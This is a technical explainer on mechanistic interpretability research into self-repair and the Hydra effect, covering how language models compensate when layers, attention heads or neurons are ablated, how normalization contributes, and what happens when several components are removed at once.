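Wang and colleagues thought that GPT-2 small might have backup heads because OpenAI trained it with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. Chinchilla 7B is a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. McGrath and colleagues were trying to automate ablation experiments when they noticed that the rest of the network changed its computation as they removed parts.

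They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace those it lost. They admit that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head becomes more important, and the increase usually doesn't make up for the whole loss.

### The protocol

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to test methods for editing single facts in a model. (The Hydra paper mistakenly credits it to Wang and colleagues.) Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct completion is "baseball". McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts, probably the same set as the 1,209 known facts that Ahmad and colleagues used from the same release.

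For each prompt and each layer $k$, the experiment has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and note the top word, the one with the highest logit. Compute how much each attention and MLP layer contributes to that word's logit at the last position, with the final normalization held fixed.
2. Run the prompt again, replacing the output of layer $k$ at the last position with its output on another prompt, and let the later layers compute as usual. Repeat this with 15 different prompts and average the results.
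3. Compute every later layer's contribution to the same word in these ablated runs.

On average, the replacement reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to about zero, but the effect of individual replacements varied widely. The replacement doesn't change earlier positions, so the stream at "Wagner" still holds whatever the model has computed about him, and later attention layers can still read it.

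### Contribution and loss disagree

The first two steps measure each layer's direct effect and total effect. By the inequality in the first section, the top word's logit should fall by at least as much as the ablated layer contributed. In Chinchilla 7B, the logit fell by less for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

When the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, something after the ablated layer has changed, either a later layer's output or the normalization. Simple redundancy would not produce this gap, because it leaves the two effects equal.

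McGrath and colleagues first looked at individual prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top word than in the clean run, while the other attention layers contributed almost the same amount. The late MLP layers still lowered the top word's logit, but by less than in the clean run. They called these examples largely anecdotal, and then measured the effect over all prompts and layers.

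### The compensatory effect

Let $c(a^l)$ and $c(m^l)$ be the contributions of attention layer $l$ and MLP layer $l$ in the clean run, and let $\tilde c$ be the same quantities in the ablated run. The *compensatory effect* of ablating attention layer $k$ in a network of $L$ layers is the sum of all the later changes:

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \big[\tilde c(a^l) - c(a^l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \big[\tilde c(m^l) - c(m^l)\big].$$

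The second sum starts at $k$ because each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number. If the ablated layer is an MLP layer, both sums start at $k+1$. With the normalization fixed, the compensatory effect is the indirect effect from the first section, and the total effect is the compensatory effect minus the ablated layer's clean contribution.

Suppose attention layer 18 contributes 2.0 to the logit for "baseball", and the later layers respond as follows (the numbers are invented):

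| Later layers | Clean run | Layer 18 ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Other attention layers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| MLP layers | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

The compensatory effect is 1.4 and the total effect is −0.6, so the later layers restore 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues report roughly the same share for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, where compensation is strongest.

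For each ablated layer, they plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's contribution, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the compensation for each additional logit the layer contributes. It was below one for every layer after layer 13, so the layers after the ablated one made up for only part of the loss. The fit is not very informative for the first and last layers. Ablating early layers does a lot of damage, but they have almost no direct effect to compensate for, and the last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

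The variance explained, a separate quantity, measures how closely the points follow the line. It peaked at 92% for layer 23, so the size of the response at that layer can be predicted well from how much the layer contributed. This doesn't mean that 92% of the loss was restored, since a network that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would have a variance explained of 100%.

The source of the compensation changed with the depth of the ablated layer. Growth in later attention layers contributed much more when the ablated layer was early. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers that opposed the top word less. The name "Hydra effect" therefore fits worst at layer 23, the most regular case, because later layers added hardly any new support for the word there.

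Strong compensation this late can be consistent with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely changes the outputs of later layers. A change that is small relative to a later layer's whole output can still offset much of the lost logit if it points along the top word's direction. The models and prompts also differ between the two studies.

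### Erasure and self-repair as toy functions

McGrath and colleagues reduce the two responses to one equation. An input $u$ sets an activation $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $f$ stands for everything downstream. They ask which functions $f$ leave $y$ unchanged when $x$ is set to 0, and give two answers:

$$\text{erasure: } f = -x, \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

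With $u = 3$, they give:

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | $3 - 3 = 0$ | $3 + 0 = 3$ |
| $x$ set to 0 | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 + 3 = 3$ |
| Direct effect | −3 | −3 |
| Compensatory effect | +3 | +3 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is zero under erasure because $x$ never reached the output, and zero under self-repair because a second route supplies the same 3. As with the opposing and backup heads in the previous section, the two cases differ in the clean run, where $f$ is −3 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

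The self-repair function also depends on the replacement value. If $x$ is set to 1, a value it might take on another input, $f$ is still 3 and the output rises to 4. Erasure gives 0 for any replacement value. A third function, $f = u - x$, matches self-repair both in the clean run and at $x = 0$, but it has no switch. At $x = 1$ it adds 2, so the output stays at 3.

That third function is close to what Ahmad and colleagues propose for real networks. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the signal in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of those 68 in the direction that compensated for the loss. McGrath and colleagues compared the clean run with an average over replacements, so their results do not show whether layer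 20 switches on or responds in proportion.

Erasure, at least, also appears without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found that in ordinary runs, an MLP layer's output tends to point against the outputs of the attention layer just before it and of the previous MLP layer, while the outputs of attention layers tend to align with one another. This may differ from the erasure in Chinchilla 7B, though, because it was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and involves whole vectors rather than the top word.

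### Ranking layers by ablation

Many methods for finding the important parts of a network ablate each part in turn and keep those whose removal does the most damage. Suppose layer P adds 2.0 to the top word's score and later layers restore 70% of that when P is ablated, while layer Q adds 1.0 and later layers restore none of it. Ablating P lowers the score by 0.6 and ablating Q lowers it by 1.0, so the method ranks Q first, although P adds twice as much when nothing is ablated.

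Ablation ranks the layers in the wrong order because later layers restore a larger share of some layers' contributions than of others. If the share were the same for every layer, the measured effects would shrink but keep their order. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would make the errors largest for the most important components. They still think automated ablation can work, since compensation is usually incomplete and the remaining damage carries some information.

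Ranking layers by clean contribution also has problems, because it misses early layers, which act through later ones, and overrates any layer whose output the late MLP layers partly cancel. An engineer who wants to delete a layer should look at the damage that remains after compensation, but explaining how the intact model arrives at "baseball" requires both the contributions and the later outputs that partly cancel them.

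Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the same difficulty arises in philosophy. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so a simple test of dependence wrongly implies that her throw didn't cause the break. Mueller classes the Hydra effect as preemption and argues that ablating parts one at a time will find the first cause and miss the backup.

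Ablation detects the first cause in Chinchilla 7B because compensation is only partial. If compensation were complete, as in the toy function, ablating $x$ alone would miss the first cause here too. Preemption describes only part of what McGrath and colleagues found. Attention layer 20 might be a backup cause, like the second thrower, but an MLP layer that lowers the logit of "baseball" by less after the ablation is not a second source of the answer.

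### What the experiment leaves open

All 1,209 prompts are short factual statements, so McGrath and colleagues ask how often the effect occurs across the full range of text a model is trained on, and whether the length of the text matters. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the first question in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by ablating single heads on general text. They found compensation there too, though it was imperfect and noisy.

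The 70% figure also comes from a single model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured compensation on the name task from the previous section, using Pythia models trained on the same data. They removed heads that retrieve the right name until the lost contribution was 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up for all of the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it made up for only about a quarter, leaving a loss of 0.38 logits. Other tasks could give different shares, but there is no reason to expect 70% to be typical.

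Gupta and colleagues also count normalization separately, which the compensatory-effect formula leaves out. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads of GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from weaker suppression of the name, and 0.14 from normalization.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so they don't know whether the growth in attention layer 20 comes from one head or many, whether the same heads respond on every prompt, or what in the residual stream those heads respond to. They also don't establish the cause. One conjecture is that training occasionally breaks parts of the network by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such losses. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, instead trace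 the effect to hierarchical structure in the training data.

The measurements also track only the logit of the top word. If a late MLP layer lowers the logits of the top word and the second-ranked word by the same amount, the odds between them don't change, so some of the apparent erasure might only adjust the model's confidence. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest looking at a wider range of words.

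An attention layer can also write information that later layers use but that doesn't directly raise any word's logit. When layer 18 is ablated, layer 20 might restore this information, or it might restore only the logit. McGrath and colleagues say that distinguishing these cases would require ablating several parts at once.

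## Removing single attention heads on ordinary text

The Chinchilla results came from removing whole layers on short factual statements. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time while the model processed ordinary text. They tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Meta's Llama-7B on text from The Pile, the large mixed collection used to train Pythia. They ran the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens each, and the others on fewer.

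### The measure

Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation, replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. At every token they recorded the logit of the word that actually came next, after subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary. (McGrath and colleagues had followed the model's own top word instead.) Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} ,$$

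where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word. Its output on unrelated text adds about nothing, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss.

This is the total effect minus the direct effect. Unlike the compensatory effect of McGrath and colleagues, it includes any change in the final normalization.

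The measure can also be negative. This happens when removing a head that supports the right word lowers the logit by more than the head contributed, because later parts of the network relied on its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than self-repair, and they leave it aside.

A given head matters on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect cases where the head did nothing relevant. Most of the comparisons therefore use only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The results describe each head where it contributes most, which is also where other parts of the network are most likely to have a similar effect.

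### Partial on average, erratic on single tokens

Compensation appeared in every model family tested, mostly in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete. For many heads in Pythia-1B, removal lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over the full million tokens. The share of the direct effect that compensation restored varied so much between heads that no single percentage describes a layer or a model.

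Compensation varied even more between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For two of the heads, the network clearly compensated on average, but on some tokens it restored almost none of the lost effect, and on others the logit ended up higher than in the clean run. A third head, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, but this effect had no visible relation to the change in the logit, as one would expect if the network made up for nearly all of the head's contribution.

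McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly poor relation for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results, but the results were no cleaner. Some of the scatter may come from the replacement values, since a value taken from one unrelated text can be unusual.

When Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head from the last layer of a Pythia model, the network still made up for part of the loss. In these models, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer process the same input in parallel, so only the final normalization and the output matrix come after that head. This suggests that some of the compensation has a cause that doesn't involve later layers.

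### How normalization restores part of a logit

Suppose the final residual stream has two entries and is the sum of two outputs, $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The output step divides the stream by its length and reads the first entry as the logit. (Real models divide by the standard deviation or the root mean square of the entries, which is proportional to the length once any mean has been subtracted.)

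| | Stream | Divided by | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (4, 2) | 4.47 | 0.894 |
| First output removed | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.447 |
| First output removed, scale frozen | (1, 2) | 4.47 | 0.224 |

With the scale frozen, the logit falls by 0.671, which is the direct effect. In the real ablated run it falls by only 0.447, a third less. The second output is still $(1, 2)$ and nothing else in the network has responded, but the second output is now divided by a smaller number, so it contributes twice as much to the logit.

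The general formula takes two steps. Let $r$ be the final stream, $u$ the direction along which the output matrix reads the correct word's logit, and $S$ the scale, so that the clean logit is $r \cdot u / S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta H$ and the scale to $S'$. The direct effect changes by $\Delta H \cdot u / S$, so the new logit is

$$\frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\big).$$

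Subtracting the clean logit gives the equation in Rushing and Nanda's paper:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

In the example this is $(2-1)\times 0.894 + 2 \times (-0.671) = -0.447$, as in the table. If we now subtract $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ from both sides, we get the self-repair that normalization causes:

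$$\text{self-repair} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\big).$$

The second factor is the part of the logit that remains at the old scale. The amount restored therefore depends on what the other components contribute to the word's logit, and it can be the same for two heads with very different direct effects.

This explains some of the erratic results. Removing one head from a large network changes the scale only slightly, but the remaining logit can be large. If $S/S'$ is 1.02 and 10 logits remain, normalization adds 0.2. For a head that had contributed 1 logit, this offsets a fifth of the loss. For a head that had contributed 0.1, it is twice the loss, so the correct word's logit *rises* when the head is removed. This happens whenever the ablation shrinks the scale by a larger fraction than it shrinks the unscaled logit.

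Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from a fixed offset in some models. It can widen the gap between the top-ranked word and the others, but it can't return a word to the top after the ablation has lowered its rank. If the correct word's remaining logit is below the vocabulary average, a smaller scale moves it further below that average.

### Why the scale usually shrinks

Write $q$ for the rest of the stream and $h$ for the head's output. Setting the head to zero changes the squared length from $|q + h|^2$ to $|q|^2$, a decrease of

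$$2\,q \cdot h + |h|^2 .$$

This is positive unless the head writes fairly strongly against the rest of the stream. Zeroing a head shortens the stream even when its output is orthogonal to the rest ($q \cdot h = 0$). Resample ablation replaces the output with another of roughly normal size, which restores the $|h|^2$ term, so the stream shrinks mainly when the original output was better aligned with $q$ than the replacement is. This is likely on tokens where the head strongly promotes the right word, because other components tend to promote the same word.

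Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for head L11H2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on its top 2% of tokens. The scale shrank on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages don't apply to heads in general. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one last-layer head changed the scale far more than mean or resample ablation did, but all three methods had similar effects for another head in the same layer.

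Zeroing a single last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by about 5%, which would add about half a logit to a word whose remaining logit is 10. For one such head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation raised the correct word's logit on some tokens where the head had supported that word. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would conclude that the head had been suppressing it.

### How much of the compensation is normalization

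For each token in a head's top 2%, Rushing and Nanda divided the compensation from normalization by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The averages were around 30%, the paper's summary figure, in many layers of most models.

Without the filter and the limits, the averages were meaningless, because dividing by a tiny direct effect produces enormous ratios. But the limits also distort the average. Two tokens with −50% and +50% average to 25% instead of 0 once the negative value is set to zero. The paper notes that the 30% figure could partly reflect normalization restoring more than the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. In places, it also describes the figure as 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1 logit and 0.6 returns, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair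 is only 0.18. The paper recommends treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise share.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and compared the change in the logit with the usual estimate, which holds the normalization scale fixed. Over 1,000 sequences, the estimate was off by an average of 49% of the true change's typical size. They then replaced the normalization steps one at a time with division by a constant, training the model a little more between replacements. This necessarily made the estimate exact, and the loss rose by at most 0.1 on their cleaned test set, so GPT-2 evidently doesn't need this form of compensation to predict text well.

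Normalization restores a smaller share on the name task. Gupta and colleagues zeroed retrieval heads in six Pythia models until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. Normalization restored 0.12 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.05 in the 12-billion-parameter one, or 15% and 6% of the amount removed. These values are probably low partly because the study scored the gap between two names, which was about 4 logits in the clean run. Rescaling changes that gap less than it changes the larger full logit of a confidently predicted word.

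The replacement value also matters. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in an activation from a statement with the opposite truth value, which doesn't shorten the stream as deletion does. Normalization then accounted for at most 4.5% of the later units' response in the cases they checked. Rescaling also can't explain a unit that opposes the answer in the clean run and supports it in the ablated run, because multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign.

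Normalization doesn't explain the backup heads of GPT-2 small either. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with every normalization scale fixed at its clean value. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the growth of other heads vanished on average. Fixing the scales also improved their ranking, raising the probability that it placed a backup head above another head from 0.941 to 0.983.

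Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the scale as a remedy, along with avoiding zero ablation. But an ablation with a frozen scale misses the effect of neurons that act by changing the scale. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but barely affect any logit directly. They change the length of the residual stream, which makes the whole prediction more or less confident. When Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated three such neurons in GPT-2 medium, the loss changed clearly, but in the version without normalization it didn't change at all. The self-repair formula also misdescribes these neurons. Because their direct effect is near zero, the formula counts any rise in the logit after their removal as compensation, even though the removal caused almost no direct loss.

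### Single neurons that oppose a head

McGrath and colleagues had traced part of the compensation to late MLP layers that lower the top word's logit, but lower it less after an ablation. To look inside such a layer, Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11, a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct word rose the most.

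On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct word's logit in the clean run and lowered it less in the ablated run. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. So a layer can raise a word's logit overall while some of its neurons lower it, and measuring the whole layer would not reveal those neurons.

A few neurons can make up for a noticeable part of a removed head's contribution. The last layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the strongest compensating neuron restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 on more than 40% of that head's top tokens. In many cases, the top few neurons together matched most of the layer's total compensation.

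That match is less straightforward than it sounds, because roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled. As an invented example, if a layer restores 0.3 logits in total, its ten strongest neurons might add 0.5 while hundreds of others subtract 0.2. The ten would then account for 167% of the compensation. The opposing role was also less consistent in Llama-7B, the largest model, where only the top neuron had a negative contribution in the typical clean run. In the three smaller models, several of the top neurons did.

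Gupta and colleagues found something similar among attention heads. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the direct contributions of all the other heads, excluding those that suppress copied names, changed by a net total of only 0.07 logits. But the damage increased by 0.30 logits when the 34 heads that responded most helpfully were held at their clean outputs. A small net response can thus consist of larger responses that offset each other, though the 0.30 figure also includes effects on later layers.

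The opposing neurons vary with the text. On the tokens where the network compensated most for L10H11, no neuron appeared in the top ten more than 16% of the time, though the same neurons often recurred within one prompt. This would make sense if they are *suppression neurons*, which lower the logits of a particular group of related words. Which neurons respond would then depend on the word the head had been promoting. Lad and colleagues found suppression neurons concentrated in the last few layers of every model they studied, where they outnumber the neurons that promote words.

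A neuron's opposition to a word in the clean run is weak evidence that the neuron has anything to do with a particular head. A very large number of components push each word up or down, so the most negative ones will always look as if they specifically oppose it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined words that had lost out to another prediction and found that thousands of components pushed them down. The negative contributions were about as concentrated as they would be with randomly shuffled signs, and removing the eight strongest raised the losing word about as much as it raised another candidate. The evidence from L10H11 is stronger because the neurons' opposition weakened when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. But on each token they picked the neuron with the largest rise out of 3,072, which favours extreme cases.

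Rushing and Nanda conclude that compensation is unlikely to have a single explanation, a view that Ahmad and colleagues dispute.

### Can ablation still find the important heads?

If the network compensates for part of every loss, a search that ablates heads one by one might miss heads that matter. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about this, because such a search only has to decide which heads belong to the mechanism, and a few heads matter a great deal while most hardly matter. For example, if one head contributes 2 logits and a typical head contributes 0.02, the first head's measured effect is still 30 times larger after the network compensates for 70% of its loss.

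The argument depends on compensation being partial and on averaging over enough tokens for the erratic cases to cancel out. The authors acknowledge that the argument is weakest for heads near the cutoff, because uneven compensation can decide which of them pass. They also warn that compensation can be complete on narrow tasks. It was nearly complete on the name task, where removing all three name movers of GPT-2 small barely changed the result.

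Backup heads are even harder to find by removing one head at a time. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, and a backup head ranked above a head that isn't a backup with probability 0.603, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Missing the backup heads matters little when describing how the intact model finds the name, but it makes it harder to predict what happens when the name movers fail.

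*Induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, may be an exception to compensation. Rushing and Nanda report that, in their experience, these heads don't seem to benefit from it, and they count this against their tentative idea that successive layers keep improving a draft prediction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models. The models lost as much as 63.7% of their gain on repeated sequences, but GPT-2 medium lost only 4.7% and GPT-2 large 3.6%. These larger GPT-2 models have many other heads that could do the same job. If those heads were already doing it before the removal, the small loss reflects redundancy rather than compensation, and it doesn't contradict the impression that induction heads go uncompensated.

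## Removing several parts at once

Damage is the clean output minus the ablated output, so it is positive when ablation lowers the output. If the parts of a network acted independently, the damage from removing a group of them would equal the sum of the damage from removing each part alone. In trained networks, it is often much less than that sum and sometimes much more.

Three ways of combining two parts show what to expect. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when intact and 0 when ablated.

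| How the output uses the parts | Output | Damage without $a$ | Damage without $b$ | Sum | Damage without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own contribution | $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each needs the other | $2ab$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Either one is enough | $2\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these ADDER, AND and OR gates. In the four-neuron network, the effect of zeroing two neurons together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing $h_1$ and $u_2$ together has an effect of 2, but their separate effects add up to only 0.5. Zeroing $u_1$ alone has an effect of 3, but zeroing $u_1$ and $h_1$ together has an effect of only 1.5, because $u_2$ then switches on.

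### Less damage than the sum

Accordion, the 24-layer language model in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), can run some of its layers twice. At the highest setting, layers 7 to 18 each process the stream a second time, with the same weights, before the next layer runs. The researchers deleted the second pass of chosen layers, kept every first pass, and let the later layers recompute. They measured the rise in loss on 1,800 documents of web text, mathematics and code, in millinats (thousandths of a unit of loss). A rise of 10 millinats lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%.

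| Layers that lose their second pass | Sum of separate removals | Joint removal | Joint / sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 0.33 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 1.01 |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 1.00 |
| 10, 11 | 14.13 | 6.70 | 0.47 |
| 9, 10 | 14.91 | 14.45 | 0.97 |
| 9, 11 | 14.49 | 16.56 | 1.14 |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 | 0.25 |

Deleting the second pass of layer 8 alone raises the loss by 9.07 millinats, but deleting the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9 together raises it by only 8.07. Similarly, deleting only the MLP half of all twelve second passes raises the loss by 38.23 millinats, almost three times as much as deleting those passes entirely.

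Accordion's training probably explains part of this. The model was trained at five settings, with the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of these layers repeated. Deleting all twelve second passes exactly reproduces the setting with no repeats, whereas deleting only layer 8's produces a sequence of computations that never occurred in training. Some of the damage from a single removal may therefore come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state, and that part would disappear when all twelve are removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the second passes of layers 7 to 9 also produces an untrained sequence, yet it does only a third as much damage as the three single removals added together.

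Neighbouring layers in the table seem to interact more than distant ones, although the effects of removing layers 9 and 10, which are neighbours, are nearly additive. The spaced groups also contain different layers from the adjacent groups, so the comparison can't show that distance is the cause. Zhang and colleagues add that a low ratio alone is not evidence of compensation. To establish that, they would have to measure how the later layers' outputs change after the removal.

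### More damage than the sum

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found the opposite pattern in ten small transformers that sort lists of integers. Each has four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer. Ye trained them on lists of 3 to 7 numbers, tested them on longer ones, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Ye then removed parts that rank high by gradient size but low by the damage their removal does. Removing one such part lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a network lowered it by 43.8 points.

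Ye's claim that the joint drop is 14 times what the individual results predict comes from dividing the joint drop by the average single drop rather than by the sum of the single drops. That sum would be about 6 points for a group of two parts and about 12 for a group of four, so the joint drop would be roughly 7 or 3.5 times the sum. The results also vary a lot between networks. In one, joint removal took accuracy from 73% to zero, although the single removals had slightly improved it on average. In another, single removals lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points and joint removal lowered it by only 14.

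Measuring accuracy can produce this pattern even if the parts don't interact. If two parts each add to the right answer's lead, like layers 5 and 9 in the earlier example, the logit losses from removing them add up exactly, but accuracy doesn't fall until the lead is gone. Ye attributes the collapse to parts that compensate for one another, but parts that merely duplicate one another would produce the same collapse when combined with this threshold.

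### Two meanings of redundancy

Researchers use the word *redundancy* in two opposite senses. Ye uses it for groups whose joint removal does more damage than the sum of the individual removals. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it for groups whose joint removal does less. That study zeroed all 15 pairs of six important heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Removing two first-layer heads together did 0.732 of damage, while the damage from removing each alone summed to 2.244. For heads in different layers, the joint damage was about equal to the sum. The two first-layer heads produce similar outputs, but they are not redundant in the sense that each can fully replace the other. If they were, removing either alone would do little damage, whereas removing one did more damage on average than removing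 both.

Removing several parts together often seems to do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features three at a time from a model of single-cell biology. Of 5,000 downstream effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum, 5.8% were about equal to it and 0.14% were larger. The ratio of joint effect to sum averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) studied medical language models. Removing attention heads and MLP neurons together from one of them, AlphaMed-8B, had an effect 1.8 smaller than the sum, which was about 7.6. The gap was at most 0.36 in the other models, and the study does not interpret gaps that small without a repeat measurement.

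### The interaction term

The same arithmetic applies to a single part and the rest of the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it to show why two standard ways of measuring a part's importance give different results.

Take a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as a name-task sentence and its three-name version. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output, where $r$ is 1 if the network reads the clean prompt and 0 if it reads the corrupted one, and $m$ is 1 if the part has its clean activation and 0 if it has its corrupted one. Four runs give all the combinations, and from them

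$$\begin{aligned}
\text{effect in the working model} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) \\
\text{effect in the corrupted model} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) \\
\text{interaction} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) .
\end{aligned}$$

The interaction is the effect in the working model, which the paper calls the *natural indirect effect*, minus the effect in the corrupted model, which it calls the *pure indirect effect*. "Indirect" means the prompt's influence that passes through the part, so it includes what earlier sections called the part's direct effect.

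Suppose the part contributes 2 with its clean activation and 0 with its corrupted one, and the rest of the network also contributes 2 or 0, depending on the prompt.

| Output | $Y(1,1)$ | $Y(1,0)$ | $Y(0,1)$ | $Y(0,0)$ | Effect in working model | Effect in corrupted model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum, capped at 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
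| Product | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

When the output is capped, the rest of the network already supplies most of what the output can use, so the part matters less in the working model than it would with the rest removed. The part has no effect on a product unless the rest of the network is working too.

Ordinary ablation takes place in the working model, so its result always includes the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the part's activation or everything that bypasses the part unchanged, or if the output adds the separate effects of changing each, as it does when everything downstream is linear. Otherwise, its size depends on how far the two prompts move the activations and how strongly the downstream function curves.

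How well the two effects agree depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The researchers ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings. It was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ in one word, which changes from singular to plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. With three different names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

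Using very similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks among the 26 most important. With the three-name prompt, one of them, L5H5, ranks second.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, because they then know the true mechanism. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001. A method can therefore pass tests on those networks without having to account for interactions.

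### Interactions in the name circuit

The two effects can differ greatly in a real model. For the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 sentences, each paired with a three-name version, and measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. L9H9, one of the three name movers, has an effect of 2.575 in the corrupted model, the largest of any head, but only 0.294 in the working model, where it ranks twelfth. The interaction is −2.281, so nearly all of the head's potential contribution does not show up in the working model.

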